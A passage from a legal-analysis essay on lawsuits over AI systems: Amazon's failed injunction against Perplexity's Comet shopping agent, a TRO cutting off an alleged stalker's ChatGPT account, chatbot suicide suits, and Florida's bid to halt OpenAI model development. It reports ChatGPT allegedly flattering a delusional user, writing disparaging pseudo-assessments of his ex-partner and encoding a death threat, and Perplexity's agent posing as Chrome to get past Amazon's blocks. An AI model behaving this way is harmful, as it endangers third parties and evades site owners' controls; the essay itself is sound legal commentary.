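Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. It wanted the Assistant at least to identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity declined, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and that Perplexity later brought the feature back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon's technical blocks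 and cease-and-desist letter did not keep the Assistant out.

Amazon also objected that private account information was going to Perplexity's servers and that the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, Perplexity replied that Amazon's real worry was shoppers seeing fewer ads, which Amazon disputes. Amazon could easily have had all three concerns.

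### An order on hold for 148 days

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued. The case then moved as follows:

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and requests an injunction | – |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants it but delays it for seven days | 125 |
| 16 March 2026 | The Ninth Circuit stays it during the appeal | 7 |
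| 11 June 2026 | The Ninth Circuit hears argument | 87 |
| 4 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit vacates the injunction | 54 |
| 18 August 2026 | Amazon asks for a rehearing | 14 |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit refuses | 23 |

The injunction existed for 148 days but never took effect. Chesney delayed it for the first week, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it was due to take effect that Tuesday. Amazon had already waited four months for Chesney to rule. The first injunction against Napster also never took effect, but that gave Napster's users only a few more months, while Comet's users could keep sending the Assistant to Amazon indefinitely.

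Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained and certify that it had complied. According to Mealey's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026), the ban also covered providing access, so Perplexity could not have avoided it by leaving the last click to the customer's browser.

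Perplexity could probably have stopped the Assistant from shopping on Amazon within days. The Assistant cannot shop without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the company could have stopped sending instructions for Amazon's account pages, even to customers with an old version of Comet. StreamCast had no such control over the copies of Morpheus already on people's computers. The order also required Perplexity to destroy data, which a successful appeal could not have undone. Without the seven-day delay, Perplexity might have had to delete the data before any appeals judge reviewed the order.

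### What Chesney found

At a hearing a few days before she ruled, Chesney said she might issue a brief order "if I do what I'm inclined to do" (Miller, 2026, *Amazon likely to win US injunction blocking Perplexity AI shopping agent*). She then issued a brief order finding for Amazon on all four factors.

Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue, and on California's equivalent. Chesney saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated both, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), although Wilson Sonsini says she considered it a close question. She reasoned that the Assistant had customers' permission to use their accounts but lacked Amazon's, which was the permission that counted.

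She took this from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a website that combined people's social media accounts in one place. The site's users had given it permission to access their Facebook accounts, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

Chesney also found that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored an injunction. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy calls her reasoning on these factors "thin and largely circular" in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Because her reasoning was brief, the appeals court had few findings to defer to. More detailed findings might have protected the order on the issue of harm, but would not have helped on the legal question that decided the appeal.

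### Who enters the computer

To win under the federal act, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Amazon had convinced Chesney that it met the loss requirement. *Power Ventures* had mostly concerned authorization, but Judge Milan Smith, writing for the appeals panel, first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

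The Supreme Court defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel first found that Perplexity's own computers did not do that, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Rijo reports that the judges found the clearest technical description in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with several other organizations.

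The panel then asked whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. The act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," and that the user is the person who enters Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not count as entry.

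Even if the Assistant is a tool, Perplexity could in principle be the one using it to enter Amazon's computers, because "whoever" includes companies. At the June argument, Judge Eric Tung, another member of the panel, suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers itself, Stockopedia reports. That analogy would have made the case much more like *Power Ventures*, but the panel did not adopt it. The deciding factor was the path the data took. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, while Perplexity's instructions always passed through the customer's computer.

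The judges were also cautious because the same definition of access applies in criminal cases, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, its customers might be committing a crime by helping. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant. EFF had raised a related objection to Chesney's approach, that a company could turn unwelcome research on its website into a crime by sending the researcher a letter.

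Amazon's state claim failed for the same reason, but the panel's reasoning is less convincing on this claim. California's law also covers someone who *causes* a computer to be accessed. The judges accepted that the state definition of access may be broader than the federal one, but said the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on which button to click on Amazon's page, and this seems to cause the access, even if the user causes it too.

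### How the panel weighed harm and new technology

A weak legal claim would have been enough to defeat the injunction under the ordinary test. The panel also considered the other three factors, possibly because of the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale. If the claim was as close as Chesney thought, Amazon might have argued that it raised "serious questions," but Amazon would then have had to show that the hardships tipped sharply in its favor, and the panel found that they favored Perplexity.

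Amazon's main evidence of irreparable harm was that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. The judges considered this more abstract than the damage to a shop's reputation when customers do not receive what they ordered. They also thought that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a bad purchase. That is plausible, although some customers would presumably blame Amazon if they had to return the goods.

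Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk was limited too, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon would have had a stronger case if it could have documented a theft of account data through the Assistant. In the Amsterdam case, Offlimits gave the judge a video that Grok had made three days before the hearing, which was much harder to dismiss as speculation.

The balance of hardships followed largely from the merits. Courts give little weight to a company's loss of illegal business, but Perplexity's business was probably legal under these two statutes, so its losses counted. On the public interest, Smith wrote that keeping the Assistant out of the store would give consumers less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

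AI developers will surely quote that sentence when they oppose other injunctions, because in it Smith treats the slowing of a new technology as a harm to the public as well as to the company that owns it. But Smith called the burden "needless" because the conduct probably broke neither law. A plaintiff who shows a likely violation and a serious injury could concede that an order would slow the technology and argue that the delay is justified.

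The Supreme Court's remark in *Winter* about unknown effects suggests that a technology's newness can also support an injunction. Amazon made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, which warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents." The panel was more worried about the unknown effects of the injunction. At the June argument, one judge raised the "unintended consequences" of upholding it under a law passed long before modern AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). A judge who stretches an old criminal law to cover a new product may also restrict products the court has not considered. That concern is much weaker when the plaintiff sues under a law that clearly covers the conduct.

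### Amazon's best reply

Amazon's strongest argument concerns a customer who tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without mentioning Amazon. According to Amazon's petition, Perplexity's "reasoning layer" can then direct the Assistant to enter the Amazon store, present the customer's saved login and click through secured pages. Amazon argued that in such a case "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store" and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

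This exposes a gap in the panel's reasoning. The customer decided to buy paper towels, but software under Perplexity's control selected the store. The argument is weaker when the customer names Amazon, as in the panel's example. Even a customer who makes a vague request has saved an Amazon login and switched on the Assistant, which also weakens the argument. But it will get stronger as people give agents broader instructions and check their work less often.

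Amazon also argued that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact or follow *Power Ventures*, according to MLex (2026). The first argument was hard to sustain because the meaning of "access" is a question of law, not fact. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

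### What the ruling leaves open

The panel limited its decision to the meaning of access under the computer-crime laws and to the way the Assistant used Amazon.com, on the evidence available before trial. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the result might change if the company had more control over its agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website's.

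Which computer contacts Amazon directly could matter a great deal, because a developer can run an agent's browser on its own servers instead of the customer's device. The customer could make the same request and receive the same paper towels, but the developer's computer would contact Amazon. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to run the browser on the customer's device, whether or not that makes the agent safer for Amazon or its customers.

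In a footnote, the panel said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, who in the panel's view are the ones accessing Amazon. Amazon could try to sue them to stop the agent, but suing its own customers one at a time would be expensive and unpopular.

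Amazon moved toward contract law in September, when it filed an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers had done, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The appeal decision depended on those servers not having contacted Amazon's directly, so evidence that they had would remove its factual basis. The trial court does not appear to have ruled on the new claims yet.

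The evening before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, without seeking a court order. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing either, so a website can sometimes detect an agent without the developer's help. A block that works is much faster than an injunction. Amazon went to court over Comet after its blocks failed.

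A website owner can win on a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not access "without authorization" under the federal act. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a consent judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

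Amazon would first have to show that Perplexity itself was bound by the store's conditions or had wrongfully led customers to break them. To get another preliminary injunction, it would also need stronger evidence of irreparable harm, because the Ninth Circuit has already called its existing evidence weak. Courts usually remedy a broken contract with money, so Amazon would need to explain why damages could not compensate it for the Assistant's visits.

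## Doe v. OpenAI: a one-day order over one user, and other chatbot harm suits

In April 2026, a woman in San Francisco obtained an order against OpenAI one business day after applying. Amazon waited four months for a ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent, but the woman asked for much less, mainly that OpenAI keep one man off ChatGPT.

### What Doe alleged

The woman sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Thursday 9 April under the pseudonym Jane Doe. The *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT heavily for months and came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, allegedly told him that powerful people were watching him and that he was a "level 10 in sanity." It also wrote dozens of reports about Doe styled as psychological assessments, one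 of which scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and professional contacts, and later threatened her life.

OpenAI had received two warnings about him. In August 2025 its automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down. The company rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologized for the inconvenience. In November Doe reported him by name. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she heard nothing more.

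Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. On 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release.

Doe had never seen the man's chats, so her lawyers pieced the story together from the reports, his messages, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied her on. They cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of planned violence, but it may have been innocent. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specializes in free speech, guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that it concerned the man's theory about sleep apnea in pregnancy.

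### What she asked for and what she got

Doe applied for a TRO on Friday 10 April, and Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the request the following Monday. The left column below comes from Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and the right column from Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

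| Doe's request | Result on 13 April |
|---|---|
| Block the man from his account and all other OpenAI products | Account stays suspended until 6 May |
| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | No order reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No order reported |
| Warn the police and other potential victims of any threat | No order reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | Chat logs go to her lawyers by 17 April |

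She also wanted early access to OpenAI's internal messages about the August flag, and asked Kahn to waive the bond.

OpenAI had already suspended the account. The company says it did so on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation. Doe's lawyers say it agreed to the suspension only on 9 April, after they had given notice of the application. The order therefore mainly prevented OpenAI from restoring the man's access before 6 May. This mattered because the company had shut his account once before and reopened it. The chat logs probably mattered more to Doe, because OpenAI had not agreed to hand them over and they could show whether the man was still planning to hurt her.

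The application fitted California's two-factor test unusually well. A private plaintiff gets no presumption of harm, but Doe could describe specific threats from a man a court had just released, and suspending one account was almost no burden on OpenAI. Her lawyers cited a California Supreme Court ruling that a judge must grant a preliminary injunction when refusal would greatly harm the plaintiff and the order would barely harm the defendant. On the merits, they relied on the duty not to expose someone to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. OpenAI's own flag was good evidence that it could have foreseen trouble.

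Their weakest point was how much the suspension would protect her. The man could leave threatening voicemails without ChatGPT and open an account with another company. He had allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a death threat in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, but free websites do that too. The suspension would at most have cut off one source of encouragement and official-looking reports.

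No public report appears to cover what happened on 6 May or afterward. The suspension may have lapsed, the two sides may have agreed to extend it, or Kahn may have granted a preliminary injunction. The case shows how quickly a judge can grant a narrow TRO, but not whether the order would survive a fuller hearing or an appeal.

### The man who was not in court

The man whose access Kahn restricted was not a party to the case and did not speak at the hearing. Volokh had noted in an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Doe's lawyers said nothing about the man's right to use ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI raised that right at the hearing, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. According to Volokh's research assistant, who attended, the company argued that a ban on using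 ChatGPT for any purpose was far too broad. Volokh understands that Kahn did not discuss the point.

The first part of the objection concerns prior restraint, which means forbidding speech in advance. The presumption against it is so strong that in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government invoked national security. An order that stops a man from writing with ChatGPT also stops him from using it to write things that nobody could punish. The second part is that the First Amendment also protects receiving information, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that this covers users' access to a chatbot's answers.

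OpenAI could have chosen to ban the man without raising any constitutional question, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. But a court is part of the government, and Volokh argues that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by making a private company silence someone for them. He asks whether a judge could order Google to close a person's Gmail account on the same grounds.

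Doe's side can reply that the order restrained a dangerous course of conduct. Threats of violence are not protected speech, and courts routinely order stalkers to stay away from their victims and stop contacting them, even though those orders also limit what they can say. Kahn did not ban any message or opinion, the suspension was to last 23 days, and the man could still write, publish and use other chatbots. By contrast, the law in *Packingham* closed off much of the internet to a whole class of people, including many who had served their sentences.

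This answer works well for the threats and the reports about Doe, but less well for everything else the man did with ChatGPT. Kahn could have tried a narrower order that forbade only chats about Doe. But that would have restricted speech based on its subject, which courts distrust even more, and OpenAI would have had to monitor everything the man wrote. A short suspension of the whole account may have been more practical.

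His absence is harder to justify. Volokh accepts that the state can limit the speech of people it has jailed or committed, and that such an emergency order may be defensible, especially when a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. A court had found this man incompetent, but none had convicted him of a crime. It would have been better to notify him and, given his condition, appoint a lawyer to speak for him before 6 May.

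### What other plaintiffs want courts to order

Most people who sue over a chatbot have already been harmed, so they mainly want damages. Their requests for injunctions usually concern other users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. She asked for damages and for the company to stop using her son's chats to train its models. In December 2024, two Texas families went further and asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company proved it had fixed the dangers they described.

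The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, made the most detailed requests. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they ask for age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. They also want quarterly audits by an independent monitor. A judge could check compliance with most of these measures, so they suit an injunction better than a general duty to be safe would.

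Kentucky's request has the opposite problem. The state sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that it wants the company barred from "future false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices" in connection with the app. An order in those words would do little more than require the company to obey existing consumer-protection law. It could fail for the same reason as the FTC's order to LabMD, which did not specify what the laboratory had to do. Kentucky also wants civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

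Pennsylvania brought a narrower claim in May 2026, when it sued because a Character.AI bot had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania license number. The state wants a preliminary injunction to stop bots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. It relies on its Medical Practice Act, which does not require it to show that anyone was individually injured, as the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) notes. A ban on claiming a license would be clear and easy to obey, but a ban on medical advice would need to define the term, since millions of people ask chatbots about symptoms such as headaches. No ruling on the request appears to have been published.

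All these requests are slower than Doe's, and California's procedure has added to the delay. In February 2026 a state judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until one trial judge could take them over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination should save money and prevent conflicting rulings, but it is a poor way to get an urgent order. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause a federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

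### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech or a product

Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that they compared the chatbot's characters to those in video games. This was a serious argument because the Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech.

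On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind these chatbots, is speech, but she left the question open. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as quoted by Brittain (2025). She also accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. By that reasoning, OpenAI could assert the same right for the absent man in Doe's case, although it was not an ideal advocate for him because Doe was suing it for helping him.

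Conway also allowed the claims that treat the app as a defective product, but only for defects in its design, not for the ideas or expressions in it (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The line is easy to draw in some cases. An order requiring the makers of Wren, the invented chatbot, to verify ages or stop sending children messages at 3 a.m. would concern how the product works, while an order forbidding Wren to express sympathy with despair would concern what it says. Much of what the parents object to falls in between. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes results from design choices, but users experience it only through the chatbot's words.

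FIRE, a group that defends free expression, calls Conway's analysis cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. That fairly describes the older cases, in which families blamed songs, films and games for a death. But unlike a song, a chatbot composes each reply for one user and can respond to signs that he is in danger. This seems a good reason to allow damages, even if the words count as speech.

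It is a weaker reason for an injunction. A court that awards damages for a harmful conversation does so after a trial about what the chatbot actually wrote. A court that bans a kind of conversation must predict which future answers will be harmful, and it will stop some that would have helped. So a judge could rule for Garcia on every point in Conway's decision and still refuse, as a prior restraint, an order controlling the chatbot's words. Plaintiffs who want an injunction have good reason to ask for design changes. (Whether computer code is itself speech is a separate question, which matters most for models whose weights are public.)

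No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, because she refused to let the defendants appeal early and the case then settled. The argument continues in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow whose husband died in the shooting says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has also argued, in asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defense would be harder to make against Doe, who had reported the man by name.

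### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. This is why people defamed on Facebook usually cannot sue Facebook. The law can block injunctions as well as damages. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court overturned an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove posts that a trial judge had found defamatory. Three of the seven justices relied on section 230. A fourth, Leondra Kruger, cast the deciding vote on the ground that Yelp had not been a party to the case and had not had its own day in court. Her reasoning is close to Volokh's objection about the absent man.

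Companies that store other people's material raise the two defenses together. When a plaintiff sought a TRO in 2024 over a published incident report, Amazon Web Services (2024), which rents out computing power and storage, argued that the order would be a prior restraint and that section 230 barred it.

A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to this protection, because the statute does not cover information that the company helped to create, and the developer's model writes the answers to users' prompts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that AI-generated text would fall outside section 230. A developer could still invoke the statute when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats what the user typed. No court appears to have settled the question, and Conway did not need to.

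Section 230 looks like a minor obstacle in Doe's case because neither of her claims depends on treating OpenAI as the publisher of someone else's words. She objects to reports ChatGPT wrote and to OpenAI's decision to restore a dangerous man's account.

### Changes that no court ordered

The companies changed their chatbots while these suits were pending, but no American court appears to have ordered a developer to redesign a chatbot to protect users' mental health. Character.AI announced guardrails for children on the day Garcia sued (Value the Markets, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*), and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In May 2026 it began offering Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert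 if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm (Rinkerman).

The lawsuits very probably hastened these changes, some of which resemble what the plaintiffs wanted. But Trusted Contact is optional and for adults, so it falls well short of the mandatory alerts to parents that the Raines requested. The parties in *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado suit over a girl's suicide, told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia and other families settled at about the same time. They have not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company promised to change anything.

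A company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time, as OpenAI did when it reopened the man's account. Yet the safeguard makes an injunction harder to get, because the company can argue that the danger has passed. Plaintiffs do best if they can show, as Doe could, that the company has already reversed the same measure.

Legislation may help plaintiffs more than the early rulings have. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see. An injured person can sue under it for damages and an injunction. A family that showed a company had no suicide-prevention protocol could ask a judge to order one without first persuading the court that a chatbot is a defective product.

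### Orders against the people who misuse AI

A court can also restrict the people who misuse an AI system rather than its developer. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime group from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools to run text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google, the plaintiff, persuaded the judge that the group's phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers, had "threatened the security of the internet."

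An order like this avoids most of the problems in Doe's case. Fraud is not protected speech, the ban covers only the scams, and the people it restricts are named and can object in court. But the order is hard to enforce, because members of a criminal group in China are unlikely to obey an American judge, who cannot easily fine or jail them. Google could already close their Gemini accounts without a court order. The order may be more useful against outsiders, since Google can show it to web hosts and other AI companies, and any that knowingly kept helping the group could be in contempt.

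Doe could have asked for an order forbidding her former boyfriend to use any chatbot to write about or threaten her. She had already obtained an emergency protective order against him. He would have had a chance to respond, and the ban would have covered other companies' chatbots, but it would have depended on him to obey it, and a court had recently found him incompetent. OpenAI could keep his account closed even if he didn't cooperate.

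## Florida v. OpenAI: a request to stop the development of new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a broader order than Jane Doe did when she sought to keep one man off ChatGPT. He wants the court to keep every minor in the state off it and to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside party approves their safeguards. No American court appears to have granted anything like the request to stop development.

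### A summer spent on which court would hear the case

Uthmeier sued on 1 June 2026 in the state circuit court for Highlands County, in central Florida. According to the Florida Phoenix, the 83-page complaint named five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including consumer deception, negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a defective product without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. The state also wants damages and up to $10,000 for each violation.

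The complaint contrasts OpenAI's advertising with what ChatGPT does. One campaign showed the chatbot helping run a 2,000-acre farm, and posts aimed at parents presented it as safe for teenagers. The state says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that when Uthmeier announced the suit, he said he wanted OpenAI to pay and to add parental controls.

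OpenAI moved the case to federal court. A company can often do that when the plaintiff comes from a different state, but not when the plaintiff is itself a state, so OpenAI needed a question of federal law. It found one in the complaint's references to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state asked Cannon on 10 July to send the case back.

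Florida had disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Florida also had a practical reason to rely on state law alone, since it would generally have had to file a COPPA claim against OpenAI in California. A federal judge told Florida in its case against Meta that plaintiffs must generally file such claims where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*).

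The federal court sent the case back to Highlands County in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported the ruling on 10 September, 101 days after Uthmeier sued and two months after he asked for the case to be returned. No court had yet ruled on whether ChatGPT was dangerous or its advertising deceptive. The choice of court could still decide the outcome, because a federal judge would probably have required Uthmeier to prove that irreparable harm was likely. Under *E-Racer*, he does not have to prove this in state court for his consumer-protection claims.

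### Six requests, from children's data to new models

Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction on 28 September. The left column of the table combines the accounts in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Stan, Rohrer, 2026) and *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026). The requests that a judge could most easily check come first.

| What Florida wants the judge to order | How someone could check | What the order would have to define |
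|---|---|---|
| No collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Inspect consent records | How OpenAI must find out who is under 13 |
| No minors in Florida on ChatGPT | Try to open accounts as a minor | Which age check is good enough |
| No misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable | Read the advertisements | Whether "safer than our last model" counts |
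| No "human" attributes, including first-person language | Search the chatbot's replies | Which other traits count as human |
| No prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Examine design documents and test chats | When a follow-up question is useful to the user |
| No developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved | Inspect training records, once the terms are clear | "New model," "guardrail" and the third party |

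The first request would add little to what the federal children's privacy rules already require. The ban on first-person language would be easy to check but awkward to apply, because a user who asks for a cover letter needs ChatGPT to write "I." The order would have to distinguish the chatbot's own voice from text it drafts for someone else. OpenAI would also object to the ban as a prior restraint, since it dictates the words of future answers.

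The request about new models is the least specific, although it would have the largest effect. According to the complaint, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. The motion would have to specify whether an update of that size counts as a new model, and whether a small research model that OpenAI never plans to release does. A judge could borrow a threshold from legislation such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Guardrail" is harder to define, because it could mean a filter on the finished product, a limit on what an agent can reach during testing, or a way of training the model to behave better.

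### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

Uthmeier has asked for a similar ban before. In August 2025, federal judge Mark Walker denied his request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat under a Florida law that keeps children off certain social media and limits teenagers' accounts. Walker thought the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). But that November, a divided panel of the federal appeals court for Florida let the state enforce the law while an appeal continued, so Walker's view may not prevail.

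The request against OpenAI is in one way more ambitious than the one against Snapchat, because Uthmeier is asking a judge to derive a ban on everyone under 18 from a general law about unfair and deceptive practices. In the Snapchat case, he could rely on a statute in which the legislature had set age limits. Legislatures have mostly chosen narrower rules for chatbots. Scribner cites Nevada, which forbids AI systems to pose as mental-health providers, and California, which requires crisis protocols and alerts to parents when a child disables safety settings.

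OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for minors, in August 2026. A judge who thought the ordinary chatbot unsafe for a 15-year-old could order OpenAI to keep minors on the teen version. That order would be easier to defend than one excluding minors altogether. The state would then need evidence about the teen version. The motion quotes researchers who tested how ChatGPT interacts with minors and concluded that "there are no guardrails" (Walker and Lotz), but that finding would help the state only if it described the product minors now use.

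### OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it

The state presents its motion as something OpenAI's leaders have in effect already supported. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state argues, as Stan reports. This refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he cannot steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier added that if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down," he could join the request.

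Rohrer quotes two other warnings in the motion. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote in September that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level." Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, said no other human activity was as dangerous.

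Courts usually exclude what people said outside court, but a party's own statements can be used against it. Altman's remarks fit that exception because he is a defendant. Christiano's might qualify, since the foundation is also a defendant, though OpenAI can say he was giving a personal opinion. Coxon's remarks probably don't qualify if he made them after leaving the company, so the state may need him to testify.

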